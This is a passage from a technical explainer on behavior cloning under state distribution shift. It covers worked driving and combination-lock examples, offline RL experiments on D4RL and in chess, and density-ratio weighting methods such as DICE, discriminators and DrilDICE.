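When the program drives, it takes the motorway and reaches nine states for which it has no labels. If it guesses in each one, its expected return is

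1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/512 ≈ 2

The gap is therefore about 8. If its guesses are consistently wrong, it earns 1 and the gap is 9. A program that copied the novice's actions would have earned 5, so in this example, agreeing perfectly with the better advice leads to a worse result than copying the novice.

A better training algorithm can't solve this without more information. There are 2⁹, or 512, possible lists of right actions on the motorway, and the novice's clips look the same for all of them. Any policy that follows the instructor onto the motorway averages a return of about 2 over these 512 cases, so in at least one case it does no better than that.

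More clips from the novice would add no motorway labels. Weighting doesn't help either, because a weight multiplies the loss on a recorded state, and no motorway states were recorded. The guarantee for weighted training in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* therefore requires the density ratio to stay below a finite limit. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (2021) combines a few expert examples with many recordings of a weaker policy. It also requires the ratio of the expert's visits to the weaker policy's to be finite for every state and action.

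This problem also shows where results for ordinary BC stop applying. Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes:

- Easy: the candidate policies include the expert's, so enough data can bring the error to zero.
- "Goldilocks": the candidates don't include the expert's policy, but the expert visits every state that the learner will visit, at least occasionally.
- Hard: the candidates don't include the expert's policy, and the learner can reach states that the expert never visits.

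In the motorway problem, even if the candidate policies include the instructor's and the data is unlimited, the program still reaches states with no labels because the novice drove. The problem would be easy under these conditions if the instructor had driven.

The engineer could ask the instructor to label the motorway states. Or the model might contain a rule that holds for both town and motorway driving, as in the earlier example where following distance was proportional to speed.

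### A path the behavior policy rarely completes

If the novice takes the instructor's route even occasionally, enough data will cover it, but the amount needed can be very large. A standard problem called the combination lock shows this. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of it to study learning from data collected by a policy chosen before collection begins.

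Suppose there are eleven states in a row, with two actions in each. In the first ten, the right action leads to the next state and the wrong one leads to a dead end for the rest of the episode. In the eleventh, the right action earns 1, which is the only reward. The target policy always earns it. The behavior policy chooses each action half the time, so it reaches the eleventh state in one out of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 episodes on average.

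The expert labels every state in the data, and the learner stores a separate action for each one. Its training error is therefore zero. But the chance that 1,000 episodes never reach the eleventh state is

(1 − 1/1,024)^1,000 ≈ 38 percent

If only the eleventh state is missing from the training data, the learner reaches it in every episode and guesses, so it loses half the return. It makes an error about once in 22,500 decisions on new episodes from the behavior policy, and once in 22 on the target's episodes. The ratio between these error rates is exactly the coverage ratio, 1,024. A held-out test set of another 1,000 episodes also has a 38 percent chance of never reaching the eleventh state, in which case the test error would be zero too.

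Smaller datasets may miss earlier states as well. If the learner guesses wherever it has no label, the expected loss is as follows:

| Episodes | Chance that the data miss the eleventh state | Expected loss, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91% | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 38% | 0.23 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.006% | Less than 0.0001 |

More data solves the problem here, but the amount needed doubles with every additional action the behavior policy must get right. Reducing the chance of missing the last state to 5 percent takes about 3.1 million episodes with 20 such actions instead of ten, and about 3.2 billion with 30.

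Xiao and colleagues bound the coverage ratio when the behavior policy chooses uniformly among A actions. At the k-th decision of an episode, no target policy can visit a state and take a given action there more than A^k times as often as the behavior policy does. In a problem with S states, the ratio also never exceeds A^S, however long the episode is. The combination lock reaches the first limit because only one path leads to each state. At the eleventh decision, its ratio is 2¹¹ if the data must contain the right action, but 2¹⁰ if an expert supplies the labels, because the behavior policy then only has to reach the state.

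Their main result concerns methods that learn from the recorded actions and rewards, without an expert's labels. In the worst case, any such method needs on the order of

A^min(S−1, H) / Δ²

episodes to get within Δ of the best return. This holds even if the behavior policy's return is already within 2Δ of the best. They also prove that a simple method succeeds with a similar number of episodes, apart from factors that grow much more slowly, so the requirement is exponential but finite.

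If nobody knows which actions are right, choosing uniformly at random is the best way to collect such data without adjusting the policy during collection. A behavior policy that is usually right does much better, reaching the eleventh state in 2.8 percent of episodes if it is right 70 percent of the time and in 35 percent if it is right 90 percent of the time. Whether 1,000 episodes are enough can therefore depend on a modest difference in skill.

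Density-ratio weights don't help this learner because it already fits every label it has. DAgger is much faster than collecting more of the same data. Even starting with no data, it needs at most eleven episodes to label the whole path, because each episode labels at least one new state.

### A model too simple for both kinds of state

Now suppose the data cover everything, but the model can't represent the target policy. Each drive begins with a choice of route and then passes ten junctions. The instructor gives way at narrow junctions and goes at wide ones, and each right action earns a reward of 1. The program learns her choice of route, but it can learn only one action for all junctions.

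The junctions are 90 percent narrow and 10 percent wide on the novice's route, and 10 percent narrow and 90 percent wide on the instructor's. The program's actions don't affect which junction comes next, so its mistakes don't compound.

| Rule | Error at the novice's junctions | Error at the instructor's junctions | Return lost when driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give way | 10% | 90% | 9 of 10 |
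| Always go | 90% | 10% | 1 of 10 |

BC on the novice's clips learns to always give way, and more clips only make that result more certain. Weighting the clips by density ratio reverses the result. A narrow junction gets a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, and a wide one gets 0.9/0.1 = 9. The weighted error is then 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 for always giving way and 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1 for always going. These are the errors on the instructor's route, so training now selects always going, the better rule there.

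Hidetoshi Shimodaira established the general result in 2000. A model that can't represent the true function converges to the best approximation for the training inputs, but with density-ratio weights it converges to the best approximation for the inputs it will receive in use. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) explains this result and extends it to kernel ridge regression, a family of methods that includes very flexible models.

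Weighting also makes the data less informative, because a few examples determine most of the result. A common estimate of the effective number of examples divides the actual number by the average squared weight. Here that average is 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1/81, or about 8.1, so 1,000 of the novice's junctions are about as informative as 123 from the instructor's route. Gogolashvili and colleagues show that a well-chosen cap on the weights can speed up learning. In this example, a cap of 3 still selects the right rule, but any cap below 1 selects the wrong one.

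Even the right weights leave an error of 10 percent, which only a more capable model can remove. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why a robot may be unable to copy its expert everywhere. Its body may differ from a human's, and its joints wear with use. Its sensors may miss something the expert can see, such as a hand gesture at an intersection.

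Information hidden from the program makes the weights harder to calculate. Suppose a driver gives way or goes depending on a police officer's gesture, which the program's camera can't make out. If the pictures look the same in both cases, weights calculated from them will also be the same and won't correct the program's choice. Someone has to record the gesture separately.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues point out that a learner that can't fully copy the expert may never reach the states where the expert spends most of its time. For example, a humanoid robot might be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to reach that point.

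A change to the junction problem shows how this can make weighting harmful. Suppose the instructor's route always begins with one narrow junction, followed by nine wide ones, and a mistake at the narrow junction ends the drive. The same weights still select "always go", but the program fails at the first junction and earns nothing. With "always give way", it would pass that junction and earn 1. The rule with 10 percent error on the instructor's states therefore does worse than the rule with 90 percent error. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue for training on states that the best policy available to the learner would visit, rather than only on states the expert visits. They study methods that learn by interacting with the environment, but the same objection applies to weights chosen to match the expert's distribution.

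### How often such problems occur

The examples prove that each failure is possible, but not how common it is, because whoever constructs the problem chooses its probabilities. For example, weighting is essential with a 90/10 split but irrelevant with a 60/40 split that stays 60/40 when the cloned policy runs.

Popular benchmarks aren't a reliable guide to how common these failures are either. Spencer and colleagues found that the imitation benchmarks commonly used in 2021 belonged to their easy regime, and that plain BC solved them well. They suspected the Goldilocks regime was relatively common in real applications but did not measure this. Xiao and colleagues observed that promising results in offline reinforcement learning came almost entirely from data collected by noisy versions of near-optimal policies, a setting they considered unrealistic. A policy that is right 90 percent of the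 time often completes a path of ten decisions, so such data would rarely reveal the combination-lock problem.

It is also hard to judge from these examples how much a model's limits matter. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues consider such limits common in robotics. But large neural networks can represent many more policies than the one-action rule at the junctions, so weighting should matter less for them. Gogolashvili and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Byrd and Lipton in which weights affected a deep network early in training, but the effect faded once the network could separate the training examples.

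## Experiments that measure error at the states a policy reaches

The worked problems prove that a learner can match the target on its training states and still lose much of the return. To find out whether neural networks trained on benchmark data behave this way, researchers need to measure a network's error in the states it reaches by itself. This requires an expert that can label any state. In simulated robot tasks, researchers can train one because the simulator allows as much practice as the expert needs.

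In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) measured error at the states a policy reaches. They considered three things that might hold offline reinforcement learning back: poor estimates of each action's value, a poor method of turning those estimates into a policy, and poor actions in states missing from the data.

### One policy, three errors

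For the last of these, they measured the mean squared difference between the policy's action and a near-optimal expert's. This is the loss L_μ from the first section with a squared difference for ℓ, and they computed it over three sets of states:

| Error | States in the average (μ) |
|---|---|
| Training | 95 percent of the recorded trajectories |
| Validation | The other 5 percent |
| Evaluation | The states the policy reaches when it runs |

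The six tasks come from D4RL. In two, a four-legged robot crosses a maze; in one, a robot arm works in a kitchen; and in the other three, a robot hand manipulates a pen, a hammer or a door. D4RL supplies experts for the hand tasks. For the maze and kitchen tasks, the researchers trained experts until their performance stopped improving. They started the maze experts from points all over the maze so that the labels would also make sense in places a good route never passes.

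Each policy first learned from the recordings alone. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimated values using only recorded actions, and advantage-weighted cloning then used those values to train the policy. The policy kept learning while it acted in the simulator, which gave it data from the states it reached itself. This phase lasted up to a million steps in the mazes and 1.5 million in the other tasks. The researchers tracked all three errors during training, with eight runs per task.

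In many of the tasks, only the evaluation error fell as the return rose. The training and validation errors often stayed completely flat, so an engineer who watched only the validation error would have seen no progress. The evaluation error was the best predictor of the return among the three. Park and colleagues call the correlation strong, but they show it in plots and give no coefficient, so it is hard to say how much better a predictor it is.

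They conclude that current methods may already learn about as good a policy as they can on the states in the recordings. A flat error curve shows that the return can rise while the error stays the same, but it only weakly supports their conclusion because the error may be flat at a high level. For instance, advantage-weighted cloning copies a derived policy, which may differ from the expert's.

Part of the correlation may also arise because failure increases the measured error. A robot that tips over early spends the rest of the episode on its back, where its actions may look nothing like the expert's, which would raise its evaluation error. The researchers also acknowledge that when several actions are equally good, the measure counts a good action as an error if the expert prefers another one.

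The evaluation error combines the effects of the behavior policy's failure to visit the expert's states and the learner's own drift away from them. Measuring error at the states the expert reaches would help separate the two, but the study does not do this. If that error were low and the evaluation error high, the learner would be drifting away from states where it had learned to act well, as in ordinary BC. If error at the expert's states were high, the more likely cause would be that those states are missing from the recordings.

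A smaller experiment in the same paper is easier to interpret because it uses BC alone, with no value estimates. Two networks cloned the same maze recordings and differed only in how they received the robot's position. One got the two raw coordinates, while the other got each coordinate as 32 numbers, a smoothed indicator of which of 32 strips of the maze the robot was in. Each version can be computed from the other, so both networks had the same information. Their training and validation errors were nearly identical, but their evaluation errors and their success at reaching goals differed greatly.

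### Losses that come from the cloning method

A cloned policy can also fall short for reasons other than unfamiliar states. Park and colleagues also compared ways of turning a value estimate into a policy, in 15,488 training runs across eight environments with varying amounts of data. These included advantage-weighted cloning and DDPG+BC, which adjusts the policy directly towards actions with higher estimated value and penalizes it for straying from the recorded actions. DDPG+BC did as well as advantage-weighted cloning or better in 15 of 16 combinations of task and value estimate. The gap was widest on a simulated walking robot whose recordings came from purely exploratory policies, where DDPG+BC averaged 191 against 99.

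They give three explanations:

- Weighted cloning only produces actions within the range of the recorded ones. A program trained this way can't brake harder than the novice ever did, even if the value estimate favors it.
- A few examples can dominate. An action with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e², so the network overfits to a small part of the data.
- Every weight is positive, so training raises the probability of bad recorded actions too. If no state occurs twice, a large enough network can memorize every pair and end up as an ordinary clone of the behavior policy.

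All three can occur even on the recorded states, so a low return after weighted cloning does not by itself indicate state mismatch.

Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) agree that the extraction step matters but favor a different method in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They train an unweighted clone of the behavior policy and freeze it, then sample several actions from it at each state and take the one with the highest estimated value. On 30 simulated tasks, this averaged 68.5 percent success, compared with 47.9 percent for training the policy on IQL's value estimates. In the 2024 comparison, the same kind of selection usually did worse than DDPG+BC. The two studies use different tasks and networks, so it remains unclear which method is better. Lin and colleagues also checked how often trained policies choose actions that are rare under the clone, but they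 didn't measure error at new states, so their work doesn't test the finding about evaluation error.

### More varied data, and corrections during use

If a policy does poorly because it reaches unfamiliar states, one remedy is to record more kinds of states. Park and colleagues collected datasets for the large maze and pen tasks using expert policies with different amounts of random noise added to their actions. More noise made the recorded actions worse but made the data cover a wider range of states, and performance generally improved as coverage widened. They advise engineers to prioritize state coverage over action quality, particularly around states that a good policy is likely to visit.

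A noisy expert follows the expert's route with small deviations, so its recordings show how to recover from small errors. They provide little information about a novice who never takes that route. An instructor who labels the recordings also removes the harm caused by the noise, because her labels replace the bad actions and leave the extra states in place.

The other remedy is to correct the policy while it runs. In the simpler version, the program computes its usual action a in state s and then shifts it in the direction that most increases the estimated value:

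a ← a + η × ∇_a Q(s, a)

The step size η has to suit the task, and the values used range from 0.0003 in the kitchen environment to 1 for the exploratory recordings. This first version takes one extra line of code and no retraining. A second version keeps updating the policy on the states it reaches, with a penalty for moving far from the original policy, while the value estimate stays fixed. Both versions improved on plain IQL in many of the eight tasks tested.

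The correction could produce these gains as much in familiar states as in unfamiliar ones, because the starting policies came from advantage-weighted cloning, which makes poor use of the value estimate everywhere. The value estimate is also learned from the same recordings as the policy, so it may be wrong where the policy is wrong.

Researchers have since studied adapting policies during use. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) describes goal-conditioned test-time training, which fine-tunes a policy for its current goal on the relevant parts of the original recordings. This improves performance significantly without new data. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes test-time adaptation in the problem's definition and allows only temporary parameter changes or none.

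Policies can still fail when the data covers the relevant states well. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) eliminated missing states as far as they could. They generated up to a billion recorded steps per task, about a thousand times the usual amount, and dropped test goals that might require unfamiliar states. To check the coverage, they confirmed that data from the same recording script yields near-perfect policies when there are fewer objects to handle. None of the four standard methods they tested, including BC, solved all four tasks, and all four methods failed completely at the hardest task, moving many cubes. Using networks with 591 million parameters didn't fix this. The researchers attribute the failures to the long horizon, because errors in value estimates build up over many steps and the right action depends on the state in a more complicated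 way when the goal is far off. Methods that shorten the horizon did much better.

The paper describes its work as complementary to the 2024 study, and its results don't contradict that study. The results also provide little evidence about BC with ideal labels, because the clone copied actions from recordings of a script performing random tasks. But they mean that a policy's failure on a long task is weak evidence that states were missing from the training data, unless someone has measured the error at the states the policy reached.

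### Missing returns and missing states

Return conditioning can also fail because the requested return is too rare in the data. In 2022, Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this separately from state coverage, using the point that wanders across a plane. They changed only the reward and kept the same kind of random walk, with 100 recordings of 400 steps each, so the walks covered the plane equally well in every version.

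The return-conditioned networks failed, as described earlier, when there was a penalty in the ring around the goal. Without the penalty, and with a reward only in the goal region, they still struggled, but less, since any positive return now identified a walk that had reached the goal. When the reward instead faded gradually with distance from the goal, even an unsuccessful walk had a return that showed how close it came, and the networks did well, although IQL did better. So poor coverage of returns was enough to cause the failure.

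The results were similar on D4RL's maze tasks, where the recordings are plentiful and varied but a good route has to combine parts of several of them. IQL and TD3+BC, both dynamic-programming methods, did far better than return conditioning or BC.

The pen task's human dataset has the opposite weakness, since its 25 demonstrations earn high returns but cover few states. On this dataset, return conditioning outperformed TD3+BC, which was highly unstable. IQL performed about as well as the simpler return-conditioned network and worse than the Decision Transformer. The dynamic-programming methods recovered when trained on 5,000 expert trajectories.

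| Data | Returns | States | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze recordings | Few or no complete good routes | Varied | Dynamic programming far ahead |
| Pen, 25 human demonstrations | Mostly high | Few | Return conditioning beat TD3+BC |
| Pen, 5,000 expert trajectories | High | Many | Dynamic programming recovered |

The pen comparison is harder to interpret than the one with the wandering point. A trained expert replaced the human demonstrators at the same time as the dataset grew, so the difference in results could come partly from the change of demonstrator. Training on 25 of the 5,000 expert trajectories would separate the two effects. Each result also rests on three runs, with settings chosen by their performance in the simulator, which an engineer with only recordings couldn't do. All these results are returns, which show that a policy did badly in the states it reached but not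 in which states its actions were wrong.

### Stockfish's moves in human players' positions

In chess, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) pairs a weaker policy's states with ideal labels. The states are positions from 10 million games that people played on the website Lichess. For each position, the chess engine Stockfish 16 evaluated every legal move for 50 milliseconds. The human players are the behavior policy and Stockfish is the target. The dataset has about 528 million positions, each paired with Stockfish's best move.

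The study is known for a network with 270 million parameters that reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people, at grandmaster level, without searching ahead. But that network learned to predict the value of each move. The BC variant, which learned only which move is best, appears in a smaller comparison of networks with 9 million parameters:

| What the network predicts | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move | Elo lead over BC, same games | Elo lead over BC, same number of examples |
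|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | 63.0% | 492 | 252 |
| Value of a position | 77.5% | 58.5% | 257 | 264 |
| Best move (BC) | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

A player rated 260 Elo points below an opponent is expected to score about one point in every five games, so BC was clearly the weakest of the three. Ruoss and colleagues think the main reason is that a best-move label contains less information than a value. They suspect that training on Stockfish's full distribution over moves would close most of the gap.

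State mismatch is an unlikely explanation for BC's weaker play. The value network, which predicts the value of a position, was trained on nearly the same positions from human games. It chooses a move by evaluating the position after every legal move, including blunders that hardly anyone would play, so it probably evaluates more unfamiliar positions than the BC network does. It still plays better, although it also benefits from looking one move ahead.

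The study shows that a network can generalize far beyond the exact positions in its training data. Only 14.7 percent of positions from new human games appear even in the largest training set, and most of those are openings. A learner that stored a separate label for each position would have to guess in any position outside the set, and with about 30 legal moves it would rarely guess right. The BC network, trained on a tenth of the games, chose Stockfish's move 56.7 percent of the time.

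But this agreement is averaged over human positions, so it measures error only under d_β. The researchers didn't measure agreement in the positions the network reaches in its own games, or in those Stockfish would reach. They also had no network trained on Stockfish's own games for comparison. The tournaments do test the BC network in the positions it reaches, but only against networks that learned from the same human games. The strongest network's tournament rating was 2299, against 2711 for the Stockfish setting that supplied the labels. That gap might come from state mismatch, the lack of search, the network's size, or its lack of access to the earlier moves of the game.

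Human games also cover a wide range of states. Millions of players blunder in many different ways, so their games include many positions that careful play would never produce. Driving data from a single novice who avoids motorways would cover a much narrower range of states.

Two further tests, both with networks that predict the value of each move, bear more directly on the distribution of states. The researchers normally removed duplicate positions, so a common opening counted once. When they instead drew positions as often as they occur in human games, puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3 to 49.9 percent. Only μ had changed, since the positions and labels were the same. The researchers attribute the fall to less varied training examples. In this case, following the behavior policy's frequencies worked much worse than removing duplicates, even though removing duplicates was not an attempt to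 match the target policy's frequencies.

The other test was Fischer random chess, which shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start. The 9-million-parameter network's rating against other programs was 2054 in ordinary chess and 1539 in this variant. The two ratings aren't strictly comparable, but a drop of 515 points is large given that almost all the rules stay the same. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) has since applied such tests to a transformer trained with the newer Stockfish 17.

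### A better puzzle solver that plays worse

In chess, a network can improve on a held-out test and still play worse. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, started from a strong network that chooses moves without search. They fine-tuned one copy for 2,000 steps on the solutions to chess puzzles and tested it on 100,000 puzzles it had never seen. Its accuracy rose from 93.85 to 96.80 percent, with a gain of about eight percentage points on the hardest puzzles. In 1,000 games against the original network, however, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730, and its rating fell by 258 points.

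The researchers attributed this to state mismatch, which they had created on purpose. Puzzle positions contain a winning combination, unlike most positions in a game. They didn't measure the network's errors in ordinary game positions, so their explanation is an inference from the results. It is plausible because the fine-tuning data had no quiet positions, which could have helped preserve the network's earlier skill at playing them.

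The original network has a milder mismatch. Its training games came from a program that searches, and without search the network plays less well and reaches different positions. When the researchers continued its training on games it played against itself, its rating rose by at most 17 points, with a margin of error of 8. This is only weak evidence that the original mismatch did little harm to its play, because the extra training was short and also changed the learning target from the search program's moves to the results of games.

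### Whether to count on generalization

An optimistic reading of these experiments is that large networks trained on varied data learn rules that carry over to new states, so the coverage bounds are far too pessimistic. The chess networks support this reading. The BC network almost never proposes an illegal move. Even on puzzle boards, few of which occur in the training data, its moves are legal 99.6 percent of the time. A bishop moves the same way in every position, and tens of millions of examples are more than enough to learn how.

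Park and colleagues acknowledge that, without further assumptions about coverage or structure, no method can guarantee good actions in new states. The Fischer random result is an example of such a failure. Knowledge of how the pieces move still applies in Fischer random chess, but judgments about which plans work from familiar setups may not.

The evidence favors the optimists when the states came from many different people or from a noisy expert. It supports them much less when the states came from one narrow policy, because none of these experiments tests a strong labeler on the states of a policy that avoids whole regions. The pessimists are right that results on held-out data can fail to predict how well a policy performs. In the maze, two networks with the same validation error performed very differently, and in chess, the network with the better puzzle score was a much weaker player.

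A direct test in chess could use Stockfish to label the positions that the BC network reaches in its own games, then compare the network's agreement with those labels to its 56.7 percent agreement on human positions. At about 1.5 seconds per position, one machine would take a little over a day to label as many positions as the human test set contains.

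## Methods that correct the state mismatch without new data, and their tests

Stockfish can label new chess positions whenever they are needed, but a driving instructor may annotate one batch of clips and then be unavailable, leaving the engineer with only the existing recordings. The engineer can weight the recorded states, either to resemble the distribution of states the target policy would visit or to guard against an unfavorable distribution. The engineer can also learn a model of the environment from the recordings, or keep the learner's behavior so close to the novice's that it rarely reaches states the recordings don't cover.

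### Weights from the flow of visits

Multiplying each clip's loss by the density ratio d_π*(s) / d_β(s) turns an average over the novice's states into an average over the instructor's. The engineer can count the novice's visits but has no record of the instructor's. Her visits must obey a bookkeeping rule, however: the visits flowing into a state at one step equal the visits flowing out of the states before it. If d_t(s) is the share of her drives that are in state s at step t, then

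d_{t+1}(s′) = the sum, over s and a, of d_t(s) × π*(a | s) × Pr(s′ | s, a)

The novice's visits obey the same rule with β in place of π*. Let w_t(s) be her share of visits divided by his. Dividing her equation by his gives

w_{t+1}(s′) = the average of w_t(s) × π*(a | s) / β(a | s) over his recorded transitions into s′

Both drivers begin in the same states, so the first weight is 1, and the engineer can compute the later weights step by step from the recordings. The instructor's labels give π*(a | s), which is 1 if the novice did what she advised and 0 otherwise. The engineer can estimate β(a | s) by cloning the novice.

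Suppose the instructor always takes the ring road at a junction where the novice takes it 10 percent of the time. The first ring-road state gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, and the first town state gets 0. If both roads lead to the same bridge at the same step, 10 percent of the novice's arrivals there have a weight of 10 and the rest have 0. These average to 1, which is the correct weight for the bridge because both drivers always cross it.

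Weighting whole drives would be much worse than weighting states. After five such junctions, one drive in 100,000 would have a weight of 100,000 and all the others would have a weight of zero, although no single state needs a weight above 10. *Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) builds on state weights for this reason. State weights lose this advantage if the roads never rejoin, as in the combination lock, where they are as large as the weights on whole drives.

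With continuous states, no two transitions arrive in exactly the same place, so there is nothing to average. The theorem that Liu and colleagues use replaces the averages with a test of balance. For a discount factor γ, a candidate weight w and a test function f, let

L(w, f) = γ × average of [ w(s) × π(a | s) / β(a | s) − w(s′) ] × f(s′) + (1 − γ) × average over starting states of [ 1 − w(s) ] × f(s)

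If β visits every state, w is the true density ratio exactly when L is zero for every test function f. For an f that is 1 on the motorway and 0 elsewhere, L is zero when the weighted traffic onto the motorway balances. The algorithm searches for the w that minimizes the largest imbalance over a family of smooth test functions.

Their method learns from rewards instead of cloning a policy. It adjusts a policy in small steps towards higher return and updates the weights as the policy moves away from β. It assumes that β covers the states and actions of at least one optimal policy. Intermediate policies may still take unrecorded actions, so the researchers define a modified problem in which any such action leads to a dead end without reward. No policy has a higher value in the modified problem than in the original, and a fully covered optimal policy has the same value in both.

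They compared this method with a version that lacked the state weights. The data were 500 episodes from a random policy that earned 22 out of a possible 200 for a task of balancing a pole on a cart, and 1,000 episodes from a partly trained policy mixed with 30 percent random actions for a simulated HIV treatment task. The weighted method ended ahead on both tasks, and the unweighted one barely improved on the behavior policy on the HIV task. The two methods performed alike early in training, when the learned policy was still close to the behavior policy, and separated later, as expected if state mismatch caused the difference. Results varied a lot between the ten runs.

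These tests involve reward-based learning, so they support the weights but don't measure how much the weights would help a clone. Applying the weights to annotated clips also requires the novice to do what the instructor advises at least sometimes. Steering angles almost never match exactly, so the engineer would have to allow some spread around each label.

### Weights from a classifier

If the engineer has a few recordings of the instructor's own driving, a classifier can estimate the ratio directly. The engineer trains a network, called a *discriminator*, to tell her examples from the novice's. With equal weight on the two groups, the best possible output for an example x is

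D(x) = d_π*(x) / ( d_π*(x) + d_β(x) )

so D / (1 − D) is the density ratio, a formula that *DexDICE* (2026) applies to pairs of states and actions. For a motorway state that the instructor visits ten times as often as the novice, D is 10/11, and dividing by 1/11 gives 10.

The usual application is slightly different from the annotated clips. The novice's data keep the novice's own actions, so the weights have to discard bad actions as well as correct the mix of states. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset*, separate these two effects. Suppose a share η of the drives come from the expert and the rest from β, and the learner clones them all with equal weight. In the worst case, even unlimited data leave a gap on the order of

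(1 − η) × ( J(π*) − J(β) )

because the learner copies β's bad actions in states that the expert visits. If β never visits the expert's states, this harm disappears for a learner with a separate entry for each state, but so does any benefit, and the guarantee is the same as for cloning the expert's drives alone.

Weighting the data with a discriminator can work better than cloning the expert alone or cloning all the data equally, but only if the discriminator gives similar outputs for similar inputs. One that memorizes each state-action pair separately gives weight only to pairs already in the expert's recordings, so the extra data add nothing. Li and colleagues tested their method on four simulated robots with a single expert trajectory. Cloning all the data equally beat cloning the expert alone when the extra data came from a policy's whole training history, but did worse when the extra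 data paired expert states with noisy actions. The weighted version performed well in both cases.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Discriminator Weighted Imitation Perspective for Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well such weights work with a good discriminator. They trained one on D4RL's recordings plus an extra set of expert data, then cloned only the recorded pairs whose weight exceeded a threshold. The resulting policy outperformed established offline methods on the walking, maze and kitchen tasks. An engineer with only the weaker data couldn't train this discriminator, so the experiment shows how much useful behavior the recordings contain but not how to find it without expert data.

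Xu and colleagues' method needs no expert data and starts from a value estimate. They show that a common way of training such estimates yields only an action ratio, π(a | s) / β(a | s). This ratio gives a good action no less weight on a street the target policy never uses than on its route. They recover the state ratio with the flow rule, delete transitions that get zero weight, and repeat the process on the rest.

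| Average score | Walking and running | AntMaze | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.8 | 80.3 | 74.8 |
| One round only | 73.2 | 68.8 | 70.5 |
| Filtering by action ratio | 56.8 | 51.3 | 67.8 |

State ratios look essential here, but filtering by action ratio also breaks trajectories into pieces, which distorts the value estimates. On the walking tasks, one round of filtering also did worse than IQL, which uses only action weights and averaged 77.8 in the same comparison. The gains therefore seem to come from combining state weights with repeated filtering.

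*Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning* (2023) notes that discriminators overfit easily, and *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) adds that they become biased when the weaker data far outnumber the expert's. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) points out that weighting by the expert's distribution discards good actions in states the expert didn't visit. A learner that drifts off the expert's route may need those examples.

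A discriminator could also compare the expert's states with the learner's, but it would need samples of the learner driving. ValueDICE, the method Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019) introduce in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, uses the flow rule to avoid needing those samples. It writes the function it must average over the learner's visits as ν at the current step minus the discounted expected ν at the next step. In the discounted sum over a drive, the term subtracted at each step cancels the ν term of the next step, leaving only ν at the starting states. ValueDICE can therefore compare the two distributions using only expert recordings and starting states.

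### Absent states and large weights

As in the earlier motorway problem, weighting can't add states missing from the recordings, because a weight only multiplies the loss on recorded states. The density ratio is undefined where the novice never goes. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) sets the ratio to zero there by convention, which rules out extrapolation beyond the dataset. Like the dead end in the 2019 method, this keeps a reward-based learner off unrecorded roads, but it doesn't teach a clone to drive on them.

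States that are present but rare cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the instructor spends 40 percent of her time on motorways. The table shows what happens to 1,000 randomly drawn training states as the novice's share falls, using the earlier estimate that divides the number of examples by the average squared weight:

| Novice's time on motorways | Weight on a motorway state | Effective number of examples |
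|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10 | 229 |
| 0.4% | 100 | 25 |
| 0.04% | 1,000 | 2.5 |

In the last row, the sample has a 67 percent chance of containing no motorway state. If it does contain one, that example counts as much as 1,000 ordinary ones, so the trained program depends on which example it is. The weights are correct on average over many possible datasets, but the engineer has only one dataset. This is why the convergence bound of Liu and colleagues includes the average squared weight, multiplied by the error in the value estimates.

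Xu and colleagues use a related bound for imitation with extra data. In this bound, if the largest ratio is C, N′ drives from β count as much as N′/C drives from the expert. With C = 10, a thousand of the novice's drives add about as much as a hundred of the instructor's.

### Preparing for an unfavorable mix of states

What if the engineer has no sample of the instructor's states? Seo and colleagues suggest training against the worst mix of states that she could plausibly produce. In the simplest version, an adversary chooses the distribution d with the highest imitation error, and the learner then minimizes its error on d. This is too pessimistic, because the adversary can put all the weight on one state. Their algorithm, DrilDICE, limits the adversary in two ways:

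minimize over π̂, maximize over d: average of ℓ( π̂(s), π*(s) ) over d − κ × distance(d, training data)

where d must also obey the flow rule. The first limit is the penalty, whose strength κ keeps the weights moderate. The second rules out mixes that no driver could produce, such as spending a whole drive on a slip road.

To solve this, the algorithm trains a function ν(s) that acts as a price for violating the flow rule. For a recorded step from s to s′, it computes

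e = ℓ( π̂(s), π*(s) ) + γ × ν(s′) − ν(s)

and gives the example a weight that rises with e / κ and never falls below zero. An example therefore counts for more if the learner errs there or if the step leads towards states where it errs. The learner then trains by weighted BC. When κ is very large, all the weights are nearly equal and the method reduces to ordinary BC.

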